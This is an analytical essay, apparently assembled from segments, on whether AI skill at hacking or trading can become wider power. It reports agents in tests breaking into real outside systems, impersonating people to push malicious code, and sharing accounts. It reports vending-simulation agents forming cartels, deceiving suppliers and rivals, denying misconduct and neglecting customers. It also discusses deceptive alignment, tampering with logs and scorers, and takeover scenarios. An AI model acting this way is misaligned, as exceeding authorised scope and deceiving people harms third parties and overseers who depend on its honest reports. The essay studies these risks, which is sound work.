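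When the newest agent, an internal research model, couldn't reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the machine was real and unconnected with the exercise, and stopped on its own.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it classifies the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and it was arranging an independent review by METR when it published. The description fits the second and third cases fairly well. It fits the Opus runs less well, because in those the model had identified what it was attacking. The model still kept looking for the flag, so the runs are evidence that it lacked restraint, not that it had a goal outside its task.

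### A solvable task and an open internet

The British test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in late July, with seven models, in which agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and, this time deliberately, given the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

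These rates are far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, in tests that were supposed to have no internet access. AISI also counted failed attempts, and all its agents could go online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project to help it eventually get into the simulated network. It posed as several invented people to press the project's real maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left for them. As at OpenAI, separate agents with the same task shared resources although nobody had told them to.

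According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the task. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led them to believe they had to go beyond the task's intended scope to solve it, which supports the persistence view. But in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed for the intended solution and still behaved this way, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. The persistence view could still be right, because a persistent agent may leave the permitted route when that route is merely hard. However, its prediction that sound tasks would mostly solve the problem looks weaker.

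It is unclear how well the agents knew the limits. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI concedes that it hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. It also says the evidence is mixed on whether they understood that their actions had real effects. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, AISI was uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

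None of the agents tried to break out of the secure environment or attack AISI's own systems. We might expect an agent that wanted as much control as possible to try, though an agent that already had internet access would have less reason to.

On September 28, AISI published a further test in which everything was simulated, including the people. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Testers can repeat a simulated situation many times without hurting anyone, so the test gives a better comparison between models than the July incidents do. But a model that suspects it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid, and the test did not measure why the models acted as they did.

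In tests of browsing and office work, by contrast, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, cites a simulation that flagged 34 serious cases for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. A model's behavior can evidently improve in office work and worsen in hacking exercises, so a developer who measured only one would be misled about the other. Although Astra received fewer flags overall in the simulation, it searched for credentials more often than Sol did, and an agent can use credentials for almost any task.

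## Can a trading system build up power that nobody aims at?

A trading system places its orders through an account that a broker keeps in the name of a person or company. In law the profit belongs to that account holder, so the system never owns the money it makes or loses. A stolen password, by contrast, works for whoever has it, including the program that stole it.

Calling a program an owner doesn't change this. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic instructed the model that it was "the owner of a vending machine" and had to generate profits. Legally, it owned neither the machine nor the revenue. It controlled only what Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, allowed it to control.

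### Who can spend the yield

The trading system can't spend its profit on anything other than trading unless someone moves the money or gives it a tool for moving money. The hacking system can run a new program on a captured server as soon as it gets in, without anyone's help. The idea that a human has to help turn skill into power is therefore more plausible for trading than for hacking.

But a person can help the system gain power without having any aim outside trading. Suppose a manager lets the trading system make bank transfers so that it can pay for faster price data. She only wants better trades, but the system could use the same access to pay a lobbyist. The system needs permission, and people may grant it for reasons unrelated to what the system later buys. The fund's ownership of its money also wouldn't physically stop a system that learned the bank password from moving the money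 illegally.

Cryptocurrency weakens the contrast further. The network accepts any transfer signed with a wallet's private key, a secret number, whether a person or a program signed it. A developer can therefore let an agent hold and spend money directly by giving it its own key. A person can still step in if the developer keeps a copy of the key or sets up the wallet to cap each payment. If the agent has the only copy, it holds its profit more securely than a hacking agent holds a server, since a server's owner can change the password. A court could award the money to the developer but couldn't move it without the key.

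In Anthropic's hacking test, Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number. With such a wallet, it might have bought the number itself, if the seller accepted cryptocurrency. Wallets also bring the two skills closer together, because a hacking system that steals the key to someone's wallet can spend the money at once. But a wallet only makes spending possible, so it also matters what profit-seeking agents do when nobody stops them.

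### Traders that learn to hold back

Simple trading programs can gain power over a market without anyone telling them to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several programs learned to trade for profit. The programs earned profits above the competitive level although they had no agreement, no way to communicate and no intention to collude.

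Yang (2025) explains in a set of discussant's slides, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, that the market is a repeated version of a standard model the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's model, an informed trader knows something about what an asset is worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The price responds to the total of all orders, so nobody can see who ordered what. Dou and colleagues used several informed traders and had them learn by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program estimates how much each possible action will earn in each situation, tries actions, and revises its estimates from the results.

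An example with made-up numbers and a simpler market than the one in the study shows why trading systems can profit more by buying less. Every morning, two systems learn that a share priced at $100 will be worth $110 by evening. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| What the two systems do | Shares bought | Final price | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
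| Each does the best it can against the other | 3,333 each | $106.67 | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $105.00 | $12,500 each |
| One holds back and the other takes advantage | 2,500 and 3,750 | $106.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

By holding back, each system earns 12.5 percent more. The gain comes from the people who sell to them, who get $105 for a share worth $110. The price also becomes less informative, because it moves only half of the way to the true value instead of two thirds. The gain depends heavily on the number of traders. If ten systems competed, their combined profit would fall to about $8,300 a day, and holding back would triple it to $25,000.

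Each system could earn still more by buying 3,750 shares while the other held back, so something has to prevent this. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms. The first is a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back as long as the price is what they expect and trade aggressively for a while if it isn't. In the example, a system that buys the larger amount gains $1,563 that day but loses $1,389 on each day of competition that follows, so two days of competition more than cancel the gain.

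This works only if traders can recognize cheating from the price. A final price of $106.25 could mean that the other system bought too much, or that outsiders happened to buy 1,250 shares. If outsiders' orders usually vary by a hundred shares, cheating is far more likely, but if they vary by twenty thousand, traders can learn almost nothing from the price. Consistent with this, Dou and colleagues found this mechanism where noise trading was low and many investors gave little weight to information about the asset's value.

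Under other conditions, the cause was a flaw in how the programs learn, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias and have also called "artificial stupidity". A large order loses a lot of money if noise traders push the price the wrong way. After a few such losses, a program may rate large orders so low that it stops trying them, so it never finds out that it was just unlucky. It keeps using small orders because they lose less when the price moves the wrong way. If all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious, which raises their profits.

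The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion". In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, he counted 322 uses of it and its variants in 44 pages, and asked how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement. He has a point, particularly about the second mechanism, in which no program needs to respond to what its rivals do. But his objection is about what to call the behaviour, and the traders who deal with these programs get worse prices whatever it is called.

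Each program pursues its own trading profit, and its owner presumably wants the same. Weaker competition is a by-product, so a group of trading systems can gain power over a market without anyone aiming at it, at least in simulation. This power is narrow, though, because it only lets the programs keep prices away from an asset's true value, and the extra profit still goes to their owners.

It is less clear whether real markets behave like this. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how trading works, discusses the study alongside a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high and to punish any program that undercut the others. The review also raises a concern about newer trading agents built on language models. Markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, as long as their mistakes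 are independent, but agents that run on the same underlying model may all make the same mistakes.

### A year of selling drinks

Q-learning traders can only place orders, so they can't show whether a profit goal would lead a more capable system to act outside its domain. Language models running a business are a better test. *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced a simulation in which a model operates a vending machine over a long period. Each step is easy, but performance often got worse as the run went on. The paper noted that the ability to acquire capital and manage resources has harmful as well as useful applications.

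Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, gives each model $500 and a simulated year. The model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. In at least one round, the instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize that balance. TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers can be adversarial, deliveries can fail, and customers may demand refunds.

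In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average balance of $11,182 over five runs. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make. Some models also lose money to scams that a cautious shopkeeper would avoid. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership".

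In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay one another. Most of the documented misconduct occurred in this version. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel that raised bottled water to $3. Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it months later in simulated time. Opus 4.8 joined cartels too, and threatened other agents with a price war if they broke an agreed price. When it refused to collude, it seemed worried about consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

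Opus 5 behaved similarly. It invented rival quotes to get better terms from suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports these counts and adds that Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. In one run it reasoned that ignoring customers' e-mails would save money and carried no clear penalty. It was right about the penalty, since every complaint to the simulated management got only the same automated reply.

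The agents often chose dishonest ways to pursue a goal within their field, but these results don't show that dishonesty helped them reach it. GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 in refunds and still finished first in the July Arena round with about $7,400, according to TechFeed, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic attributes the record of $11,182 to this competition, but the figure matches the single-agent test, which averages five runs. Another Claude model, Fable 5, proposed every cartel in its own Arena runs and finished behind both of its competitors.

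### More than market advantage?

Fable 5 made the clearest attempt to gain control over someone else. It planned to make a competitor buy his stock from it so that it could dictate his prices, and described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls this power-seeking. The description is fair, because a dependent competitor is useful for as long as the dependence lasts, and an agent needs to plan ahead to see the value of that.

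The plan was still about selling drinks. None of the published examples shows an agent using money or influence for anything other than increasing its final balance. The control Fable 5 sought was a means to profit, much as access to Hugging Face was a means to a better test score for OpenAI's agents.

This is weak evidence about what a profit-seeking agent would do elsewhere, because the simulation offers agents little to do besides deal with suppliers, customers and rivals. The scoring also discourages spending on anything else, since money is the score. An agent that gave $2,000 to a political campaign would finish $2,000 poorer, unless the campaign increased the agent's drink sales before the end of the year. Andon Labs could test whether an agent would lobby by adding a proposed tax on soft drinks and a council willing to listen to vendors.

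The agents also knew they were in a simulation, which is another reason for caution. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it anyway, reasoning that it could pass for "market stabilization". Elsewhere it thought it could skip a payment to a customer because the customers were part of the simulation. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what is most harmful. If so, its behaviour with real money would depend a lot on how closely people were watching.

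Evidence from real use is more reassuring, but it comes from the model's developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit. When Anthropic monitored the model's work inside the company, fewer than 0.01 percent of responses included attempts to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service. Anthropic judged that these attempts served the user's task, not a goal of the model's own. The vending results don't contradict this, since an agent that lies to a supplier to increase its balance is also serving its task. Andon Labs has also tried this kind of work outside simulation. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, which the company monitored for signs of power-seeking and deception.

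### The production web

So far, every agent has had a goal, and someone has owned the profits. A more serious challenge to the claim that conversion needs outside aims comes from stories in which power builds up even though no system or person is trying to get it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single human or machine being the cause. One of them, the "production web", goes roughly like this:

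1. Companies buy AI tools that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers gradually let the tools manage staff directly.
2. Companies that automate more grow faster, so their competitors automate too, eventually including the job of chief executive.
3. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can mine, build and compute without anything from companies outside the web.
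4. Their business becomes too fast and complicated for boards or regulators to judge whether it still serves people.
5. Production uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, and by the time people are sure of this they can no longer stop it.

The process does not depend on who carries out each part. If one company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers and the process continues. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and gives wars and economies as familiar examples. In this story, competitive pressure to produce drives the process. Drexler had expected a milder version when he compared how an economy full of AI services grows to how a plant grows towards light.

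Competition between trading funds could concentrate power without anyone aiming for it. Suppose two funds start with $1 billion each and earn 10 percent a year. The first pays all its profit to its owners, who spend it, while the second reinvests everything. After 25 years, the second fund has about $10.8 billion, or 92 percent of the money the two funds manage. This can happen without either fund planning to dominate the other, because the first fund's owners take their profits out of the market to spend on other aims.

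One reply to Critch was that a fully automated company could trade with the others and produce as efficiently as they do while still doing what its shareholders want. Competition alone doesn't explain why such a company would start using resources against their interests. A company that earns more has more to pay out, and shareholders who need clean water can spend their dividends on it. For the outcome to be bad, the owners must lose control at some point. They may be unable to tell what their company is doing, like the owners of Barak and Edelman's all-AI firm, or they may see the damage but be unable to prevent it because any company that holds back will lose to one that doesn't.

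### Losing the need for people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, gives a different account of how people lose control. Its starting point is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and publishers need readers and writers. Even people who own little can therefore withhold something these institutions need.

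If AI does the work more cheaply, this dependence weakens. Companies pay less in wages, so a smaller share of income goes to people who live by working. Governments collect more of their revenue from automated companies, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens. The companies can use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation, which weakens workers again. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Countries that live on oil revenue are a possible precedent for the change in government, because a state funded by oil depends less on its taxpayers.

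Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in a permanent loss of human influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. The question put to Critch doesn't apply to their account, because most people own few shares, so the process they describe can harm them even while every company obeys its shareholders perfectly. But in this account the companies' owners still hold power for a long time, unless they too lose track of what their companies do.

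Both accounts are scenarios of how a narrow skill could lead to general power without anyone planning it. The mechanisms they describe exist in some form today, but nobody has observed the whole chain, and people could interrupt it by taxing automated companies or sharing out their ownership.

### The owners' aims

Even if these stories are realistic, they may not refute the claim that converting skill into power needs outside aims. Owners who reinvest their profits usually want the money eventually for something outside trading, such as a comfortable retirement, a hospital named after them or, for some owners of the Medallion hedge fund, political influence. If every company in a chain serves such owners, the chain contains outside aims at every step, even if nobody in it aims at power over society.

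The claim can be defended this way, but it becomes less useful. The pension fund's members have an outside aim because they want to buy groceries when they are old. If that aim meets the requirement, almost every profitable system meets it, and a developer can't make trading systems safer by looking for owners without outside aims.

Refuting the claim would require a chain without such aims. Suppose a trust exists only to increase its trading capital, never pays anyone, and has software as its trustees. If it lobbied against a tax on trading, it would be converting profit into influence without any outside aim. But it would be seeking that influence, like the lobbying system discussed earlier, so this would not be a case of power that nobody sought.

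A trust that never lobbied could come closer to building up power that nobody aims at. Starting with $10 million and earning 20 percent a year, it would have about $91 billion after fifty years, if it could keep finding profitable trades at that size. By then many companies would depend on it to buy their bonds. Their managers might avoid any decision that could make it sell, even without being told to. Political scientists use the term "anticipated reactions" for cases where people adjust to what a powerful party would do, so that it doesn't have to act.

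The trust would then influence matters well outside trading, even though neither it nor anyone else had tried to. Strictly speaking, it wouldn't have converted its money into power, because it wouldn't have used the money for this purpose. Its influence would also favour only whatever protected its profits, whereas a human owner could direct the same $91 billion towards almost anything and could later change her mind.

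## Can training in a narrow skill produce outside aims?

The trust in that example pursues trading capital because its founder wrote the goal into its charter. AI developers can't write goals in so directly. They choose what training rewards, and the system may come to pursue something else. A system trained only to hack or trade could therefore develop an aim outside its domain, even if nobody who built or used it had such an aim.

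### Barak's question

In the online discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy warned that a system trained on short tasks might still pursue long-term goals after training. If it could tell training from real use, it could behave as expected during training and pursue its own goals later. Barak asked how the system would have acquired long-term goals. Kosoy replied, in a comment reproduced in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced creatures with many preferences unrelated to fitness. Selecting systems for short-term success might likewise produce one that has other goals and treats the short task as a means to them.

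The analogy with evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce a desire for another. It is weaker support for the idea that training produces long-term goals, because evolution selected for long-term results. An animal that stores food for the winter leaves more descendants, but a system scored minute by minute in training gets no credit for planning ahead.

GPT-3, an early language model, is another example that supports Barak and Edelman's view, along with the AI programmer. It learned by predicting the next word of human text, and its penalty was larger the less probability it had given to the right word. If the model could choose the text it had to predict, it could write "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions would be very surprising, but after about ten, the next "blah" would be easy to predict. As a made-up example, say ordinary text incurs a penalty of 3 per word,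 each of the first ten "blah"s 15, and each later one 0.1. Over 1,000 words, the penalty would be 3,000 for ordinary text and only 249 for the "blah"s. A model that minimized its total penalty would therefore write "blah" repeatedly. GPT-3 doesn't, because its training treated each word separately, just as the programmer's training treated each task separately.

This is good evidence about systems that learn one word at a time. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task is different because it must learn to accept losses now for gains later. Barak doubted that developers would train many agents this way. He noted that reinforcement learning needs more and more special tricks as the time horizon grows. He expected a car driving from New York to Los Angeles to treat the trip as many short drives, and not to have been trained with a single reward on arrival.

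### Punishing what comes to light later

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested two ways in which short-term training could produce long-term goals anyway. In one, a company uses an AI system to write its software. The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the system to explain its choices. Or it could run the code, measure how much computing power it uses, and see what users say in the first hour. The company usually learns more by running the code, so competition pushes companies towards doing that.

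But training that rewards a system for good results in the first hour also rewards it for making the results look good. The system might alter the logs or fake user reports. People will discover some of this tampering weeks later, and the company will probably label those cases as mistakes and train on them. The system could then learn not to tamper, or it could learn to avoid only the tampering that people would discover within a few weeks, which requires thinking further ahead than the original task did.

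Suppose there are 100 candidate versions of the system. Ninety tamper whenever the first hour's checks would miss it, five tamper only if nobody would notice for a year, and five never tamper. The company reviews everything after a month and discards each version it catches tampering. Ten versions are left, and the share that tamper only if nobody would notice for a year has risen from 5 percent to half. A review after two years would catch those too, but not versions that tamper only if nobody would notice for even longer. Christiano regarded this as a form of overfitting, in which a system learns the particular checks but not their purpose. He put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at about 40 percent if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time, and called the figure a wild guess.

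Edelman objected that the scenario requires businesses to ignore the danger, either because hardly anyone believes the warnings or because companies believe them but fear losing to competitors. He thought both cases would require tampering so well hidden that managers didn't expect it to hurt their own profits, which would be difficult even for a superhuman system. He compared a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which mostly harms the firm itself rather than other people, as carbon emissions do. He also thought the scenario was basically the one in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a fictional story in which society handles AI more competently than Christiano expected and the outcome is worse than he expected.

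Christiano agreed that tampering would cost companies something, but he worried that they would find it easy to fix, because developers can quickly train a capable model out of any fault common enough to affect profits. A quick fix leaves in place the models that wait longer before tampering. Another participant compared this to the overuse of antibiotics.

Barak raised another doubt by comparing the system to a consultant with thousands of years of experience who arrives, does one project and learns little on the job. If developers stop training the system before they deploy it, they can't teach it to hide from later reviews. Christiano expected developers to resume training whenever a deployed system misbehaved, and commercial pressure makes that seem likely.

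Hacking should be less prone to this problem than most work, because success is easy to check. But OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer in July 2026, so agents can still try to interfere with the check even when a task has a checkable answer.

Even if Christiano is right, the result is not an outside aim. A system that tampers only when nobody will ever find out may still have no goal except its score, which is within its domain. But its longer horizon is still a problem for a developer, because it can make it worthwhile for the system to act outside the domain in pursuit of that goal.

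### Scoring well in order to stay the same

Under Christiano's other suggestion, training could produce an outside aim directly. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a system in small steps to improve its score. Suppose that during training, a trading system acquires the goal of having as many lighthouses as possible standing in fifty years. If it understands that a low score would lead training to change its goals, it has a reason to trade as well as it can, because more lighthouses will be built if it keeps its current goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. The system will place the same orders as one that aims only for today's profit, and training can't favor either system because it responds only to the score.

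Christiano added that a great many long-term goals would lead to good scores by this route, while the only short-term goal that would do so is scoring well. He called the idea speculative but plausible, and guessed there was a 25 percent chance that the problem would become serious soon enough to matter and that simple fixes would not solve it. Counting goals is a weak way to reach such a figure, for the reason Thorstad gave about counting reward functions.

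Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that training would correct longer-term goals before a system learned to hide them. A system whose goals reached only slightly beyond the current task would sometimes give up reward now for something later, so it would score worse and gradient descent would push it back toward the task. To be deceptive, a system needs a goal long-term enough to be worth protecting and must know that it is in training. A trading system that began to care a little about tomorrow would pass up some profitable trades today, long before it understood any reason to hide this.

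A post from Redwood Research comes to a different conclusion about systems that seek reward. Such systems might respond only to the incentives that shaped them, or also to more distant ones, such as a reward that somebody might offer much later. The post argues that training probably does not discourage caring about distant incentives, because a system that cared about them would avoid letting them conflict with the immediate ones. Training would then not determine how far ahead the system's concern reaches.

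Wheaton's argument applies to a system that is still too naive to see that it will lose something by making a sacrifice, while Redwood's applies to one that already knows how its training works. Wheaton's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a narrow system would gradually develop a long-term goal from nothing. It is much less reassuring if the system has such a goal, or most of the knowledge needed to act on one, before its narrow training begins.

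Edelman had his own reasons for doubt. He expected a system with the right short-term goal to score better in training than one with a long-term goal. The first learns how to do the task from every round, while the second must also work out in each round that it should do the task well. That extra reasoning might be very short, though, since the conclusion is the same every time. Edelman suggested, without much confidence, that developers could penalize it by favouring faster systems. He also suggested that if the part of a system that holds its goal were separate from the part that pursues it, developers could act on the goal alone and discourage it from being long-term. Nobody knew whether future systems would have such clearly separate parts.

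His most important objection was that deceptive alignment would have to happen "all the time". The claim he and Barak were disputing does require that, because it says that in some key fields every powerful AI would have long-term goals. But one system with an outside aim would be enough to show that narrow training can produce such aims. Christiano agreed that the danger would be smaller if deceptive alignment happened only some of the time, but he still worried that developers might be unable to tell the deceptive systems from the others, and might end up selecting them because they worked well.

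### Credit for each step

If long-term goals come from rewarding long-term results, developers could try not to reward those results directly. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner described a training scheme called MONA, which rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement of its long-term value. The system gets no credit for a step just because it made a later reward easier to obtain. For example, a hacking system that spent its first hour preparing to tamper with the scorer would get no reward for the preparation unless the overseer approved of it.

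The scheme is meant to prevent bad behaviour that takes several steps, such as a system tampering with its own reward now to collect more of it later. Lindner said that it doesn't prevent all bad behaviour, since a system can still try to win approval by bad means within a single step.

The overseer's judgement then matters a great deal. In the discussion of the essay, Edelman considered a similar agent, one rewarded for the predicted consequences of its actions instead of the actual ones. He thought it was an interesting middle ground, but closer to a long-term agent than to a short-term one. He asked whether the agent's earlier plans would already include taking power from people, if doing so would help and the predictions were accurate enough to show it. Under MONA, a human overseer would presumably refuse to approve such a plan. That works only if the overseer understands the plan and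 looks beyond profit, since an overseer who approves of whatever makes money would teach a trading system to lobby.

### Insecure code

Experiments have found a different way for narrow training to have wide effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models that already behaved well, meaning they trained the finished models a little further on new examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that these examples showed an assistant replying with code that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling replies to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available programming model.

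In the control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also didn't change when the code came with an educational reason, such as a teacher asking for a flawed program to show to a class, so writing flawed code was not enough either. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it. An assistant that gives a flawed program to someone who wanted a sound one is careless or hostile, and a model that learns to write as that assistant would may take on the rest of the character too.

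This matters for a hacking system because its developers have to train it on flaws and exploits. If the controls are a guide, a model that learns to exploit flaws for an owner who has asked for a test should be less likely to develop outside aims than one that learns to slip flaws into the work of people who trust it, even though the skill could be nearly the same.

Few developers would deliberately train a model on sabotage, but a model can discover reward hacking by itself during training. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking learned in production training environments led to misbehaviour elsewhere. A developer who treats a faked test result as a local problem may therefore underestimate its effect on the model's other behaviour.

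It is less clear that these results show a new aim. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow fine-tuning as something that "erodes" safety alignment, and a model can lose its restraint without gaining a purpose. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent has a reason to leave the region outside its domain alone only if it has a preference about that region. If narrow training removes such a preference, the system loses an outside aim and becomes more likely to gather outside resources to raise its score, which could bring it closer to turning its skill into power.

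### Saying, doing and aiming

Reports about misaligned models often fail to distinguish three findings that support very different conclusions. The table shows how each might appear in a hacking system.

| Finding | Example | An explanation without an outside aim |
|---|---|---|
| The system says hostile things | Asked for advice on a dull evening, it recommends something cruel | It is writing as a hostile character would |
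| It misbehaves in a test | It takes over a server that its instructions put off limits | The server helps it score |
| It pursues a stable aim across tasks | In unrelated jobs, it keeps finding ways to put copies of itself on outside computers, even when this lowers its score | Hard to find |

Turning skill into power is supposed to require a stable aim. Someone who turns money into influence has to want roughly the same thing from day to day, and a cruel remark in one conversation doesn't show that a system wants anything in the next. The insecure-code experiments mainly established that models say hostile things. The July incidents showed agents misbehaving, but even when the agents helped one another, it was mostly with the same kind of test.

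Hostile remarks are particularly poor evidence of deceptive alignment. A system that was scoring well to protect a hidden goal would give pleasant answers to general questions, since hostile ones would make retraining more likely. For the same reason, pleasant answers can't rule out a hidden goal.

Seizing a resource is much stronger evidence that an agent wants control for its own sake when the resource is useless for its task. Suppose we think there is a 1 percent chance that an agent wants control of computers for its own sake. If a second server would help with the task, an agent that cares only about its score might seize it as often as one that wants control, so a seizure would leave our estimate at 1 percent. Now suppose the server is useless for the task, and that an agent that wants control would seize it 60 percent of the time, while one that doesn't would seize it by mistake 2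 percent of the time. One seizure would raise our estimate to about 23 percent, and a second would raise it to about 90 percent.

The second step is too generous because it treats the two seizures as independent. An agent that seized servers in a thousand training tasks may keep doing so from habit. Testers can distinguish an aim from a habit by checking whether the agent changes its actions to reach the same result. For example, it might break into a server where it can, rent one where it has money, and persuade an administrator to lend it one where it can do neither. Testers would also have to vary the agent's instructions and role, since an aim that disappears when the agent stops playing a hacker is only part of that role.

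Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if no combination of short-term measures of success could explain it. We could similarly say that an agent has an outside aim if no combination of scores within its domain explains what it does. Testers could never try every combination, but they could try the obvious ones, such as the score on the current task, the scores of other agents, and the chance of a better score later. An effort to improve one of these would probably explain the July agents' behaviour.

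### Where a hacking system's aims come from

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code showed that a little narrow training can change how a general model behaves in many fields. But GPT-4o could already discuss politics and cruelty before that training. The experiment doesn't show that a system trained only on code would start to give hostile advice. Such a system probably couldn't, because it would have no concept of advice. For the same reason, AlphaZero, which learned only chess, can't have goals involving newspapers.

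Today's skilled hacking systems are mostly general models, which learn about newspapers, money and governments before they practise hacking. Much of the argument about how a narrow task could produce an outside aim is therefore irrelevant to them. A general model could acquire such an aim from the human writing it first learned from, from training on another task, or from its instructions. Wheaton's objection is also weaker here, since narrow training may begin with a system that has already learned what training is.

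Barak and Edelman hoped that developers would build separate systems, such as one to write code and another to look for bugs in it, each with its own measure of success. Christiano instead expected developers to combine different kinds of knowledge in one system, for the same reason that companies hire people who understand several parts of a job. He noted that language models already combined knowledge of code, servers and users.

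The essay also suggested that developers might extract a powerful short-term component from a system with long-term goals. Its example was the chess program Stockfish, which borrowed ideas from AlphaZero. Christiano found the example unconvincing, and Edelman conceded that extraction would more likely than not be extremely hard. If so, a developer who suspects that a general model has an outside aim can't count on extracting its hacking skill without the aim. A separate hacking model trained from scratch might be safer, but it would have to learn little about people and still find flaws in software they wrote for human purposes.

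## What changes when a user supplies the outside aims?

A hacking model with no aims outside hacking and almost no knowledge of people could still serve a thief who wants money and understands people well. This is misuse amplification, in which a system's skill lets someone further pursue a harmful purpose they already have. The system needs only the skill and enough obedience to use it on request. The user supplies the strategy and whatever else is needed to profit from the results, such as a buyer for stolen records.

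How much a system can amplify its user depends on how much work it leaves to the user. Suppose a gang spends 90 hours out of every 100 breaking into networks and the other ten choosing victims and collecting ransoms. If an AI system takes over all the break-ins, the gang can rob ten times as many victims in the same working hours. A faster system can't raise that limit unless the gang also automates some of the other ten hours.

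### One fund, opposing causes

A narrow AI system can amplify a user's power even when the user has no malicious aims. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, runs the Medallion fund, which trades on the predictions of computer models. Medallion has earned $100 billion in trading profits since 1988, mostly for the firm's own employees, according to The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry*. Before fees, its returns averaged 66 percent a year from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*.

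The people the firm made rich include its founder, the mathematician James Simons, and Robert Mercer, a computer scientist who became its co-chief executive. The two men spent their money on opposing causes. The Center for Public Integrity reported their donations for the 2012 election, and the other sums below come from the Los Angeles Times' *They teamed up to conquer Wall Street* (2016).

| Cause | Simons and his family | Mercer and his family |
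|---|---|---|
| 2012 presidential election | $2 million to a group supporting Barack Obama | $1 million to a group supporting Mitt Romney |
| 2016 presidential election, up to early October | $11 million to groups supporting Hillary Clinton | $13.5 million to a group supporting Ted Cruz, and $2 million more after it switched to Donald Trump |
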